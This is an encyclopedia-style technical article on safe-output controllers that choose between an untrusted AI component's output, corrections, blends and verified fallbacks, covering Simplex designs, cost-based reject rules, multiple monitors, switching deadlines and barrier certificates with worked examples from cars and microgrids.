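# Safe-output controllers for monitored AI components

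## What is a safe-output controller?

A safe-output controller is the part of an automated system that chooses the system's output when one component is an AI that the builders do not trust on its own. The AI might be a neural network proposing a steering angle, or a language model drafting a reply to a customer. A separate check accepts or rejects the proposal, and the controller then decides whether to use it anyway, correct it, or replace it. Engineers have built such layers into railway signalling, aircraft and cars, and more recently into services that run on language models. The term is not standard. Most fields have their own name for the layer, and some treat it as part of the check and don't name it.

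### One decision, from sensor to brake

The car in this example follows the design in *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the latest in a series from the University of Illinois. Its AI component is a set of neural networks that read the car's sensors, work out what is on the road and propose an action, which is how much to steer and brake. A much simpler program, the monitor, runs beside them and uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, to decide whether something solid is in the way. The monitor's judgement is called the verdict, which is a yes or a no in this car but a score in other systems.

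The lidar program sets aside the laser returns that come from the ground and groups the remaining points into obstacles. It does not try to tell a lorry from a pedestrian, and it does not need to. In *Perception Simplex*, an earlier version of the design, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that a car can plan a collision-free path from the total area that obstacles occupy, without labelling them.

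*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), by Bansal, Kim and colleagues, works out which obstacles the program is certain to detect, an analysis made possible by the program's simplicity. The program will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. If road rules ensure that everything on the road is at least h tall, the program will detect all of it within a distance of (h − b)/k. A car that can stop within that distance, including reaction time, can stop for any stationary obstacle the rules allow. The bound therefore implies a speed limit, though this limit rests on assumptions, including that data pass between the parts without loss or delay.

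Now suppose a lorry has stopped across the lane and the networks fail to detect it, so they output a proposal to continue at the same speed. The lidar program detects the lorry, and the proposal is rejected because it violates the safety constraints. The car's motion has not yet changed.

The safe-output controller receives the proposal and the verdict. If the proposal fails the check, the controller in the 2026 design sends the violated constraints back to the networks and requests a new proposal. If the new one passes, for example by braking early or moving into a free lane, the car follows it. If it fails too, the car carries out a fallback, an action that the lidar layer has computed itself and that its designers can verify. A fallback is usually meant to bring the car to a safe state, a condition it can stay in without unacceptable risk, such as standing still off the road. The AI component,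 the monitor, the safe-output controller and the fallback together make up the protected system.

### Detecting an error and deciding what to do about it

The 2022 version of the car also had the lidar check, but it had only one reaction to a missed obstacle, a full stop. Bansal and colleagues added the request for a new proposal because full stops made the car too conservative. Given the same lorry and the same verdict, the older car stops and the newer one may change lane. (The newer design also lets the lidar layer use the networks' lane detection, so the reaction is not the only thing that changed.)

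*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats error detection and recovery as separate design problems. In its example of an emergency braking system, the car has to stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object it sensed would be stationary much of the time. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a vision system that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The sensible response is to slow down and drive closer, since the system may recognise the object at shorter range. A "reject" signal alone does not specify this response, so someone has to design it.

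Unlike a monitor, the deciding layer also needs authority over the rest of the machine. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) distinguishes monitors that log a violation or alert a person from arrangements that enforce a rule, and enforcement requires an architecture that can intercept wrong output before it spreads. If the network commands the brakes directly, the car can crash even when an excellent monitor detects the wrong command, because nothing can stop that command from reaching the brakes.

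### Four ways a decision can end

Both the AI component and the check on its output can be right or wrong. Usually the networks propose something sensible and the car does it. The controller is there for the case where the networks miss the lorry, the lidar check catches it, and the car stops in time. A false alarm occurs when the networks are right that the road is clear, but spray from the vehicle in front reflects enough laser light to look like an obstacle, so the car brakes unnecessarily. Sometimes the networks are wrong and the controller fails to prevent harm.

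Perception errors have preceded fatal collisions in real cars. Bansal and colleagues reviewed public investigation reports on fatal collisions under automated control and listed four. In three of them, the system failed to detect a large object in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer, and a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a roadside barrier). In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. They warn that the list describes how each system responded, which is not necessarily what caused the crash.

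Engineers cannot infer these four endings from the monitor's accuracy figures alone. A correct rejection prevents no harm if it comes too late or if the fallback is itself dangerous. A missed error may also do no harm. Ferreira and colleagues mention a network that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, which might not change what the car does. So engineers need measures for the whole protected system. Coverage is the share of the AI component's dangerous failures that the monitor and fallback together keep from causing harm, and availability is the share of time in which the system uses the AI's output as intended.

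Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, class needless interventions as a reliability problem. They prefer this to a safety problem because it usually requires much less rigorous assurance. Their precedents are nuclear reactor trip systems and railway signals that go to "stop" when something fails, where stopping is safe. Stopping may not be safe on a motorway, as Ferreira and colleagues note of emergency braking, and handing control to a human driver is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction. Overruling a correct AI in a car can therefore cause the kind of accident the controller is meant to prevent, so the reliability argument holds only to the extent that the fallback is harmless.

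False alarms also limit what the AI can contribute. Winther and Fredriksen observe that a monitor on the AI's output discards anything it does not recognise as acceptable, including output better than a conventional program would have produced.

### Why learned components need it

Safe-output controllers are needed because engineers cannot verify a neural network as they verify conventional braking software. To verify a program, they need a statement of what it should do, and nobody knows how to state, in terms of pixels, when an image contains a car. In practice, the training data serve as the specification. The National Academies report points out that this specification will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every camera image together with every lidar reading that might accompany it. For inputs that fall between the training examples, safety depends on the network behaving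 smoothly, and some learning methods do not produce networks that do.

The errors also come without warning. A classifier gives each answer a score that looks like a probability, but Ferreira and colleagues stress that the function usually used to produce these scores only normalises numbers and often yields overconfident predictions. One system in the National Academies report had learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background, so it would presumably have given a high score to a wrong answer about a dog in the snow. A safe-output controller that relied on the network's own confidence would let such errors through, which is why a monitor that uses a separate algorithm and reads the sensors itself is appealing.

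Proof is not available either, at least for networks as large as those in cars. Researchers can certify that some networks withstand certain narrow disturbances, such as pixel changes below a set magnitude, but the methods do not scale to large deep networks. Winther and Fredriksen say that formal verification of such networks is "not a practical reality", and Bansal and colleagues still gave the same reason for their design in May 2026. Testing remains, but Winther and Fredriksen, relying on results from 1993, hold that testing alone cannot establish the level of assurance that safety-critical software requires.

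The case for adding a monitor therefore depends on the check being far simpler than the component it checks. This is plausible for detecting obstacles, because whether something is there is a question of geometry. It is much less plausible for interpreting what is there. Ferreira and colleagues' emergency braking system cannot determine from simple sensor signals whether the object ahead is a pedestrian or a vehicle, and a car with the lidar check alone has no protection against a network that misreads a red light. Luckcuck adds that an ordinary software monitor shifts the burden of verification onto the monitor, which is likely to be simpler but faces similar difficulties. He recommends enforcing a formal specification that engineers can verify separately.

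Winther and Fredriksen think designers should first ask whether the AI has to perform the safety function at all. In adaptive cruise control, for example, AI can make the drive smoother while lidar or radar with simple rules handles collision avoidance. Where that division is possible, the case for it is strong. It is harder to apply to tasks such as recognising pedestrians in camera images, for which no conventional method works well enough.

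### Origins and names

The arrangement is older than neural networks in cars. In 1985 Alcatel Austria began developing Elektra, an electronic railway interlocking, which stops signals and points from setting conflicting routes for trains. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes two channels that the company built to different designs to protect against design faults. The checking part became known as the "safety bag", and Klein described it under that name in 1991. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype with about 100 to 200 safety conditions, written as rules in an AI programming language of the period. The AI was therefore the checker, whereas today it is usually the component being checked. The first Elektra system went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were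 running by 1995.

The other ancestor is the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2001) set out for software in general in *Using simplicity to control complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A sorting program is a simple example. A fast, unverified routine sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the items are in order and none is missing. If the check fails, a slow routine with a proof of correctness sorts the original list again. The result is always correct and usually fast. A Simplex system controlling a moving car cannot undo what the car has already done, so it must switch to the simple subsystem while that subsystem can still keep the car safe.

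Later work multiplied the names. Many of them cover more than one part, which makes papers difficult to compare.

| Name | Where it appears | Parts it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision module, switching logic | Simplex designs | Safe-output controller, often with the monitor's check inside it |
| Safety check and fallback switch logic | Course slides based on Sha's, *Simplicity to Control Complexity* | Monitor and safe-output controller in one box |
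| Runtime-assurance switch | Aviation | Safe-output controller |
| Governor, shield | Luckcuck | Monitor and safe-output controller |
| Monitor, as a "decision device" | Winther and Fredriksen | Monitor and safe-output controller |
| Safety monitor, safety kernel, safety manager, safety bag | Ferreira and colleagues | Monitor, safe-output controller and corrective action |
| Arbiter | Robotics, where several programs compete for one actuator | Safe-output controller |

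The word "controller" is the most misleading term when used on its own. In Simplex papers, the "high-performance controller" is the untrusted component, the "safety controller" is the fallback, and a separate component chooses between them.

### The missing half of the research

Calling the whole arrangement a monitor may have helped to hide the deciding layer. Ferreira and colleagues found that in most studies of monitoring for learned perception, the alert is a basic flag, and the researchers usually do not investigate more complex reactions. Earlier surveys also focus on detection because most of the literature they catalogue does. For complex systems that depend on vision, the default reactions are the two already mentioned, handing over to a human driver and emergency braking. Ferreira and colleagues' "most" is a judgement rather than a count, and it applies to research on physical machines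 such as cars, drones and robots.

Convenience probably explains part of the neglect. Researchers can score a detector on a folder of labelled images, without a vehicle or a decision about what the vehicle would do. To study a reaction, they need at least a simulator with traffic in it. They also need a fallback worth switching to. According to the survey, in many practical settings it is hard to design a simple fallback that does not itself depend on machine learning to work out where things are.

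## How does it turn a verdict into a choice?

Once the verdict arrives, a safe-output controller has four basic options. It can pass the AI component's output through unchanged, correct it, blend it with the output of a simpler program, or replace it with the fallback. Suppose a car's networks propose 25 metres per second where the monitor accepts at most 20, and a simpler program running alongside proposes 10. Passing means driving at 25, correcting means driving at 20, an even blend gives 17.5, and replacing may mean braking to a stop. (Asking the networks for a new proposal, as Synergistic Simplex does, only postpones the choice, because the new proposal needs a verdict too.)

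Replacement can be mild or drastic. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in an assurance report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, list a temporary course correction, reduced speed or capability, a halt from which the vehicle can resume, and a complete abort. Some of these actions disrupt the vehicle's operation far more than others, so a rule for choosing among them has to take that disruption into account.

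### Weighing a wrong output against the fallback

The usual rule comes from pattern recognition, where Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew from this work. Each decision gets a penalty, usually 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, with a refusal somewhere in between. For a safe-output controller, refusing means using the fallback.

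Let p be the probability that the AI's output is wrong, given the verdict. Let W be the loss from using a wrong output and F the loss from using the fallback. A correct output causes no loss, so using the AI's output has an expected loss of pW. The fallback's loss is F whether or not the output is wrong, so the fallback is the better choice when pW > F, or p > F/W.

With W set to 1, this is Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule as rejecting an input when its most likely class has a probability of at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of rejecting. In this version, c can vary between inputs, which a car needs because stopping is far more dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway than in a car park.

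The derivation assumes that the loss from using the fallback is the same whether or not the AI was wrong. If the loss is F₀ when the AI was right and F₁ when it was wrong, the threshold becomes F₀/(F₀ + W − F₁). A fallback that prevents only part of the harm has a high F₁, which raises the threshold. When the fallback is as bad as the error (F₁ = W), the threshold reaches 1 and no alarm justifies using the fallback.

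### A worked example

Suppose the AI errs 1% of the time, and the monitor catches 90% of the errors but also rejects 5% of good outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, 1,000 are wrong and 99,000 are good. The monitor rejects 900 of the wrong ones and 4,950 of the good ones, so only 15.4% of the 5,850 outputs it rejects are wrong. Of the 94,150 it accepts, 100 are wrong, or 0.11%.

If a wrong output costs 1,000, using the AI's output after an alarm costs 154 on average. The controller should therefore switch to a fallback after every alarm if the fallback costs 2, but not if it costs 200.

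| Policy | Fallback costs 2 | Fallback costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the monitor | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Use the fallback after every alarm | 111,700 | 1,270,000 |
| Always use the fallback | 200,000 | 20,000,000 |

With the high-loss fallback, following the monitor is worse than not having one. This monitor is useful only if the loss from using the fallback is between about 1.06 and 154. If the loss is smaller, the controller should always use the fallback, and if it is larger, a single alarm should never trigger it.

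Improving the AI makes each alarm less likely to be correct. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1% and the monitor stays the same, only 90 of 5,085 alarms are correct, or 1.8%. A fallback with a loss of 100 was worth using with the old AI but no longer is, so engineers should recalculate the rule when they update the AI component.

Adding a milder action can change which choice is best. Suppose slowing down costs 5 and reduces the cost of a wrong output from 1,000 to 300. After an alarm, carrying on costs 154 on average, stopping costs 200, and slowing down costs about 51 (5 + 0.154 × 300). The car should slow down, even though the alarm was too weak to justify stopping. With several actions available, the controller should choose the one with the lowest expected cost.

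### When the probabilities are unreliable

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing them exactly is impossible in practice. Rough estimates can still work if they fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if rejection costs 0.2, a two-class classifier should answer "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8, so it makes no difference whether the figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

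*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates had large errors. Fumera's group proposed a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues explain more generally that using a single threshold assumes the confidence score is equally accurate everywhere. A car might need different thresholds for night and for rain, and its engineers would then need enough recorded failures in each condition to set them.

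Another approach doesn't use the probabilities. It uses measured rates of caught errors and false alarms to choose the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost. According to the 2018 paper, earlier studies found this did better than Chow's rule on real data. It still requires the costs, which the paper describes as usually unknown in applications.

Simplex designs avoid estimating either quantity. The car built by Bansal and colleagues carries out an action from the networks only if a verification procedure confirms that the action satisfies the safety constraints. The cost rule approaches this policy as W grows, because F/W shrinks towards zero and even a slight doubt triggers the fallback. This policy works only if the fallback is always available and safe. Bansal and colleagues assume that from every state in a permitted set, the lidar layer can produce a safe action that keeps the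 car in that set. Where engineers can't establish this, they are trading one risk against another, and under the cost rule they at least have to state the values of F and W.

### More than one monitor

Two monitors can catch more errors than one, but the safe-output controller needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose one monitor catches 70% of errors and another catches 60%, each with 5% false alarms, and their mistakes are independent. If the controller acts on either alarm, an error gets through only when both monitors miss it, which happens for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of errors. The pair catches the other 88%, but false alarms rise to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If the controller requires both alarms, false alarms fall to 0.05² = 0.25%, but the pair catches only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of errors.

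The cost rule determines which alarms should trigger the fallback. If the AI errs 1% of the time, the output is wrong with probability 63% after an alarm from both monitors, 5.6% after an alarm from the better monitor alone, 3.7% after an alarm from the weaker one alone, and 0.13% after no alarm. If a wrong output costs 1,000, a fallback that costs 2 should run after an alarm from either monitor, and one that costs 200 should run only after an alarm from both. A fallback that costs 45 should run whenever the better monitor raises an alarm, whether or not the weaker one does.

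Hendrickx and colleagues note that acting on any alarm can hide the reason for the rejection. They distinguish ambiguous inputs from inputs unlike anything in the training data. The distinction could affect the choice of action, since driving closer may resolve an ambiguous shape but may not help with a kind of object missing from the training data.

All these figures hold only if the monitors fail independently, but monitors that share a sensor or a training set tend to fail together. The table shows how the figures change when the monitors' results are correlated on both wrong and good outputs. In the last column, the weaker monitor catches only errors that the better one also catches, and their false alarms coincide.

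| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, acting on either alarm | 88% | 77% | 70% |
| False alarms, acting on either alarm | 9.75% | 7.4% | 5% |
| Errors caught, requiring both alarms | 42% | 53% | 60% |
| False alarms, requiring both alarms | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Probability of error after a joint alarm | 63% | 17% | 11% |

In the last row, the most troubling case, engineers who wrongly assume independence will believe a joint alarm means a 63% chance of error, and will stop the car using a fallback with a loss of 200. With a correlation of 0.5, the true chance is 17%, and stopping is the wrong choice.

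Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority of them will detect 99.1%. Real sensors may fall short of this, they explain, because they can fail together. Rain degrades all the sensors, but probably in inconsistent ways, so comparing them should reveal many of the errors. An object missing from the training data is worse because every sensor may miss it, and their agreement then looks like confirmation that nothing is there. To reduce shared failures, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the monitor a different type of input from the AI component and running it on a different computer.

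### Waiting for another alarm

A safe-output controller can also use repeated checks to confirm an alarm. Under a persistence rule, it acts only after m alarms in the last n checks. At ten checks a second, the monitor from the worked example produces about 30 false alarms a minute, far too many for a car. If the controller requires two alarms in three checks, and the checks are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.7%, or about four a minute. The chance of catching an error that lasts for all three checks rises from 90% to 97%. Requiring three alarms in three checks cuts false alarms to about one every 13 minutes, but catches only 73% of such errors in the first three checks.

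A rule that needs two alarms can't act before the second, so it responds at least one check later than a rule that needs only one. A vehicle moving at 25 metres per second travels 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second. In their main simulations, Bansal and colleagues collected lidar readings only twice a second, and at that rate the vehicle would travel 12.5 metres while waiting for the extra check. Engineers have to add this distance to the stopping distance or lower the speed limit to compensate.

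A second independent alarm raises the probability of error from 15.4% to 77%, which is enough under the cost rule to justify a fallback with a cost of 200. Successive checks are seldom independent, though. If spray looks like an obstacle in one scan, it will probably look like one a tenth of a second later, so the second alarm adds little evidence. Errors may also be intermittent, as they were in the fatal case where the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian. A rule that requires consecutive alarms restarts its count after every gap, while a rule that requires two alarms in three checks allows for one missed detection.

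The car doesn't have to carry on unchanged while it waits. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a system that can't tell whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian and keeps both possibilities open until further observations settle the question or it has to take a safe action such as braking. Slowing down early gives it more time to observe. A rule that only waits has no such benefit. (Uber programmed its test cars to hold back hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.)

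### When no verdict arrives

Bloomfield and colleagues say one way the arrangement can fail is that the monitor sometimes takes too long to finish its checks. They suggest simplifying the checks and sending an alert when the monitor is falling behind. The safe-output controller still needs a deadline and a default action, because a moving car keeps following its last command while the controller waits for a verdict.

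The cost rule can set the default action for a missing verdict. If verdicts go missing for reasons unrelated to the AI's errors, the probability of error stays at 1%, and using the output costs 10 on average. The controller should then default to the fallback that costs 2, but not to the one that costs 200. The reasons may well be related, however, since an unusual scene can both confuse the AI and slow the monitor. If the monitor times out on 10% of wrong outputs and 0.5% of good ones, a missing verdict means a 17% chance of error, slightly higher than after an alarm. Treating a missing verdict as approval would then discard useful evidence.

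A late verdict can also be attached to the wrong output. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, guarded against this in a remote-controlled car. The program that makes the decision requests results for a labelled sensor reading and combines the replies only after matching their labels.

Their car also slows down when its computing slows down. On their track, it had to make each steering decision within 9 centimetres of travel to get round a bend safely, so they capped its speed at that distance divided by the response time. At the average response time of 130 milliseconds, the cap is about 0.69 metres per second. If sending some of the work to another computer over Wi-Fi increased the response time to 300 milliseconds, the cap would fall to 0.3 metres per second. This makes late replies less dangerous,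 but it can't help if no reply arrives.

### Correcting the output

That speed cap is also the simplest example of a correction. If the AI proposes 0.8 metres per second and the limit is 0.69, the safe-output controller sends 0.69 to the motors. Any lower speed would also satisfy the limit, but would be further from the proposal. The general rule is to choose, from the outputs that satisfy the constraint, the one closest to what the AI proposed.

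A full-sized car can't change its speed instantly, so the correction has to apply to acceleration. Suppose the limit is 20 metres per second, the car is travelling at 19.5, and the next decision is half a second away. An acceleration of 2 metres per second squared would take the car to 20.5. The largest acceleration that keeps the car within the limit is (20 − 19.5)/0.5 = 1, so the safe-output controller replaces 2 with 1. Constraints that involve obstacles have to account for what happens further ahead, and engineers can derive them from barrier certificates, functions that mark the edge of a safe set of states.

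When the output has several parts, designers must also decide what "closest" means. Suppose the AI proposes taking a bend with a 50-metre radius at 20 metres per second. The sideways acceleration is v²/r = 8 metres per second squared, and the limit is 4. The car could slow to 14.1 metres per second on the same path, or keep its speed and follow a curve with a 100-metre radius, which would probably take it out of its lane. A formula that gives little weight to changes in steering would select the wider curve. Designers can increase that weight or, better, add the lane boundary as a second constraint. If no output satisfies every constraint, the safe-output controller has to use the fallback.

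Correction keeps most of what the AI contributes, so it is attractive when the output breaks one clear limit but is otherwise sensible. It does not fix errors that the constraint doesn't cover. If the networks have missed a lorry and propose 25 metres per second, reducing the speed to 20 makes the collision slower but does not prevent it. Repeated corrections may also mean that the AI component has gone wrong, and a safe-output controller can count them under a persistence rule like any other alarm.

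### Blending two outputs

Abruptly replacing one controller's output with another's can itself cause harm. Ramakrishna and colleagues give the example of a heart pacemaker with two control programs, where a sudden jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute could make the patient dizzy. They instead compute a steering command as a weighted average, W_L × θ_L + W_C × θ_C, where θ_L comes from a neural network, θ_C comes from a conventional lane-detection program, and the two weights add up to 1. An ordinary Simplex switch uses only the weights 1 and 0.

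The car learned its weights by trial and error. Its reward after each step rose with speed and fell as the car moved away from the centre of the track, with a large penalty for leaving the track. It learned to give the network a weight of about 0.95 on straights and about 0.8 in curves. The researchers also tested fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which the car applied only when the two steering commands differed by more than a set amount. The car also slowed down when they differed.

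Ramakrishna and colleagues report that blending the network with a lane-detection program led to 60% fewer departures from the track than the network alone. At 0.65 metres per second, the car with learned weights left the track three times in ten laps. In a separate test of the curved sections at that speed, the network alone left it eight times and the lane-detection program ten times. The car ran the ten laps on the track where it had learned its weights, and the tests used small indoor tracks without steep left turns. The result shows that blending two mediocre controllers can help, but it is weak evidence of how the car would perform on roads it has not practised on.

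Blending also loses the guarantee that makes Simplex attractive. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, one program steers 10 degrees left to avoid it and the other steers 10 degrees right. Either command is safe, but averaging them equally sends the car into the obstacle. With unequal weights, a wrong command can outweigh a correct one. If the network wrongly steers 30 degrees left and the other program correctly steers 30 degrees right, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 still turn the car 18 degrees left. Ramakrishna and colleagues restrict the method to systems that can tolerate occasional constraint violations, and in their car the conventional program was itself unreliable in curves above 0.35 metres per second. Blending therefore suits comfort and smoothness better than collision avoidance.

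### Sharing information between the layers

Synergistic Simplex keeps the strict check but is designed to trigger it less often. It can request a new proposal without weakening the guarantee, because the new proposal must pass the same check. Sending information the other way, from the networks to the lidar layer, is the harder case. Certification standards prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverifiable AI output, but Bansal and colleagues set out conditions under which they think this is acceptable.

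The lidar layer may use another function's output only if faults can't spread between the functions. It may use the networks' lane detection because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection takes the other's output as its input. It must not use an earlier stage that feeds the networks' obstacle detector, since a single fault there could corrupt both the detector and the check on it. It also must not use later stages, because that would create a loop that the analysis doesn't cover.

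With lane information, the lidar layer can respond according to where an obstacle is. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and does not respond to anything further away. Perception Simplex, the older design, treats everything in view as though it were in the car's lane.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the new design keeps the old guarantee that the car doesn't collide if obstacle detection is the only function that fails. The proof is sound on its assumptions. But if lane detection fails too, the lidar layer may wrongly place a lorry in the next lane and only release the throttle, where the older car would have braked. In this situation, their formulas give the new design at least as much risk as the old one, though no more than the unprotected networks. They reply that the guarantee never covered this case, and that a car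 with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. It therefore matters a great deal how often the two functions fail together. Their definition of independence rules out one function feeding the other, but it allows both to use the same earlier layers of a network, where one fault could affect both.

They tested the lane-sharing part in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and situation. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the networks' actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected networks collided in every run, and both protected designs stopped in every run. When it was in a neighbouring lane, none of the cars collided. The older design completed the route in one run out of ten and the new one in seven, taking about 15 seconds compared with 10.5 for the unprotected networks. Ten runs are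 enough to show a real gain in this scenario, but too few to give a precise rate. All the obstacles were stationary, and the simulations assumed correct lane detection, so they did not test the new design's main weakness.

The driving network in that simulator can't accept outside constraints, so the researchers used a different planner and simulator to test the request for a new proposal. In 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane, the car completed its route 29 times. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the lidar layer would brake.

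## When must it switch, and when may it switch back?

A fallback prevents less harm the later it starts. A car that would stop comfortably if it began braking 50 metres from a stopped lorry will hit it if it begins at 5 metres. In the cost rule, F₁ (the loss from using the fallback when the AI is wrong) rises towards W as the car approaches the lorry, until even a correct alarm is useless. The Simplex architecture deals with this deadline directly.

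Simplex pairs the unverified AI component (the "advanced controller") with a fallback that engineers have proved safe under stated conditions (the "baseline controller"). At every time step, a "decision module", which combines the monitor's check with the safe-output controller, gives one of them control of the machine. The design is still current. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a Simplex layer the final safeguard in its plan for vehicles and robots that contain large general-purpose networks.

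The proof about the fallback holds only if the fallback takes over while the machine is still in the recoverable region. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines this region exactly. Let f(s, a) be the state the machine reaches by taking action a in state s, and let β(s) be the action the fallback would choose in s. The recoverable region R is the largest set of safe states that the fallback never leaves, so if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R too. The decision module rejects a proposed action a whenever f(s, a) lies outside R.

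Every action that the module accepts keeps the machine inside R, and so does every action of the fallback. A machine that starts in R therefore stays there, and so stays safe, provided that f describes the machine correctly. This argument doesn't depend on how the AI works, so Simplex suits components that engineers can't analyse.

The module has to check further ahead than the next state. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 10 metres from a lorry, has not hit anything, but it cannot brake in time to avoid a collision. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives inertia as the reason for looking further ahead.

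### How early a car has to brake

For a car whose fallback is to brake, the deadline is a matter of simple algebra. Let v be the speed, a the deceleration under braking, T the time between checks, and L the latency, which is the delay between a failed check and the moment the brakes take effect. Suppose the car only just passes a check. It travels vT before the next one, then vL while the brakes respond, and then v²/(2a) while it slows to a stop. The decision module therefore has to switch once the distance left falls to

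v(L + T) + v²/(2a).

At 15 metres per second, with 0.3 seconds of latency, 0.1 seconds between checks and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 6 + 18.75 = 24.75 metres.

A module that ignored the delays would wait to switch until the car was 18.75 metres from the lorry. The brakes would take effect 4.5 metres later, and the car would hit the lorry at 7.3 metres per second. If the car had crossed the 18.75-metre line just after a check, it would travel another 1.5 metres before the brakes took effect and hit the lorry at 8.5 metres per second.

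The formula assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes take effect, but the AI may be accelerating. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the switching distance grows to about 27 metres, so a careful designer assumes the greatest acceleration the AI can command. The road surface has a larger effect, and if rain halves the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the distance is 43.5 metres. Speed has the largest effect because the braking term grows with its square. At 30 metres per second on a dry road, the car needs 87 metres. The monitor must also be able to detect the obstacle from that far away. If it can guarantee detection only within 40 metres, the car has to stay below about 19.6 metres per second.

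A generous margin would be safe, but it would keep the AI from using road it could have used well. Designers want a boundary that always triggers the switch in time, but no earlier than necessary. They can write this boundary down for one car and one obstacle, but they need a method to compute it for an aircraft or a power network with dozens of interacting variables.

### Predicting one step ahead

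Phan and colleagues list three methods. The crudest is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the state can change in one step, and to switch whenever the machine is outside the smaller region. This takes almost no computing, but it treats gentle and violent actions alike. The second is to simulate the proposed action for one step and check where the machine ends up, which works if the model has no randomness. The third is reachability analysis. The module computes every state the machine could reach within the step, given the uncertainty in its sensors and surroundings, and switches if any of them lies outside the recoverable region.

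Reachability copes with uncertainty, but it has two drawbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that software has to enclose the true set of states in a simpler shape. It then encloses the result in another simple shape at the next step, so the excess builds up and the module switches earlier than it needs to. The computation may also fail to finish before the next decision is due.

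How serious this is depends on the machine. Mehmood and colleagues timed the calculation for seven simulated robots with 28 state variables in total. It took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop when the robots' measured positions and velocities were uncertain, and about 2 milliseconds when small disturbances affected the robots at every step. The robots made a decision every 0.3 seconds, which left ample time. However, their equations of motion were linear. According to Jäger and colleagues, tight methods for nonlinear machines are typically too slow to run during operation, and engineers usually run them at the design stage.

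### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate removes the need to compute reachable states. It is a function that is negative in every unsafe state and can't fall from positive to negative while the fallback controls the system. For the braking car, h = d − v²/(2a) works, where d is the distance to the lorry. Under full braking, d and the stopping distance v²/(2a) both shrink at the rate v, so h stays constant. If h is positive when the brakes take effect, the car will stop in time.

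The function h also gives the switching rule. While the AI holds the speed constant, h falls by v every second. The module has to switch if h would reach zero within the next L + T seconds. The threshold is d = v(L + T) + v²/(2a), the same 24.75 metres as before.

Damare, Roy and colleagues, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, automated this step for systems too complicated for such algebra. Their method, Bb-Simplex, uses a Taylor series to predict h at the next decision from its current value and first few rates of change. Cutting the series short introduces an error, so the engineers compute the largest possible error λ in advance. The module switches if the prediction minus λ is zero or less. The bound λ is valid only while every variable stays within its operating limits, so the module also switches if any variable could cross a limit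 within the next step.

The test system was a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network regulated the voltage from the solar panels, and the safety rule was to keep it within 3% of 480 volts. The fallback was a conventional voltage regulator. The barrier certificate was a polynomial with 92 terms, and the module had to evaluate it every 3.2 milliseconds.

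One experiment tested whether the module switched too early by replacing the network with a dummy that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the module switched at 492.1 volts on average, against a limit of 494.4. That was about three time steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. In another 100 runs with the real network, the module never switched. The network brought the voltage to its target in 84 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the fallback. Frequent switching would have lost much of that speed advantage.

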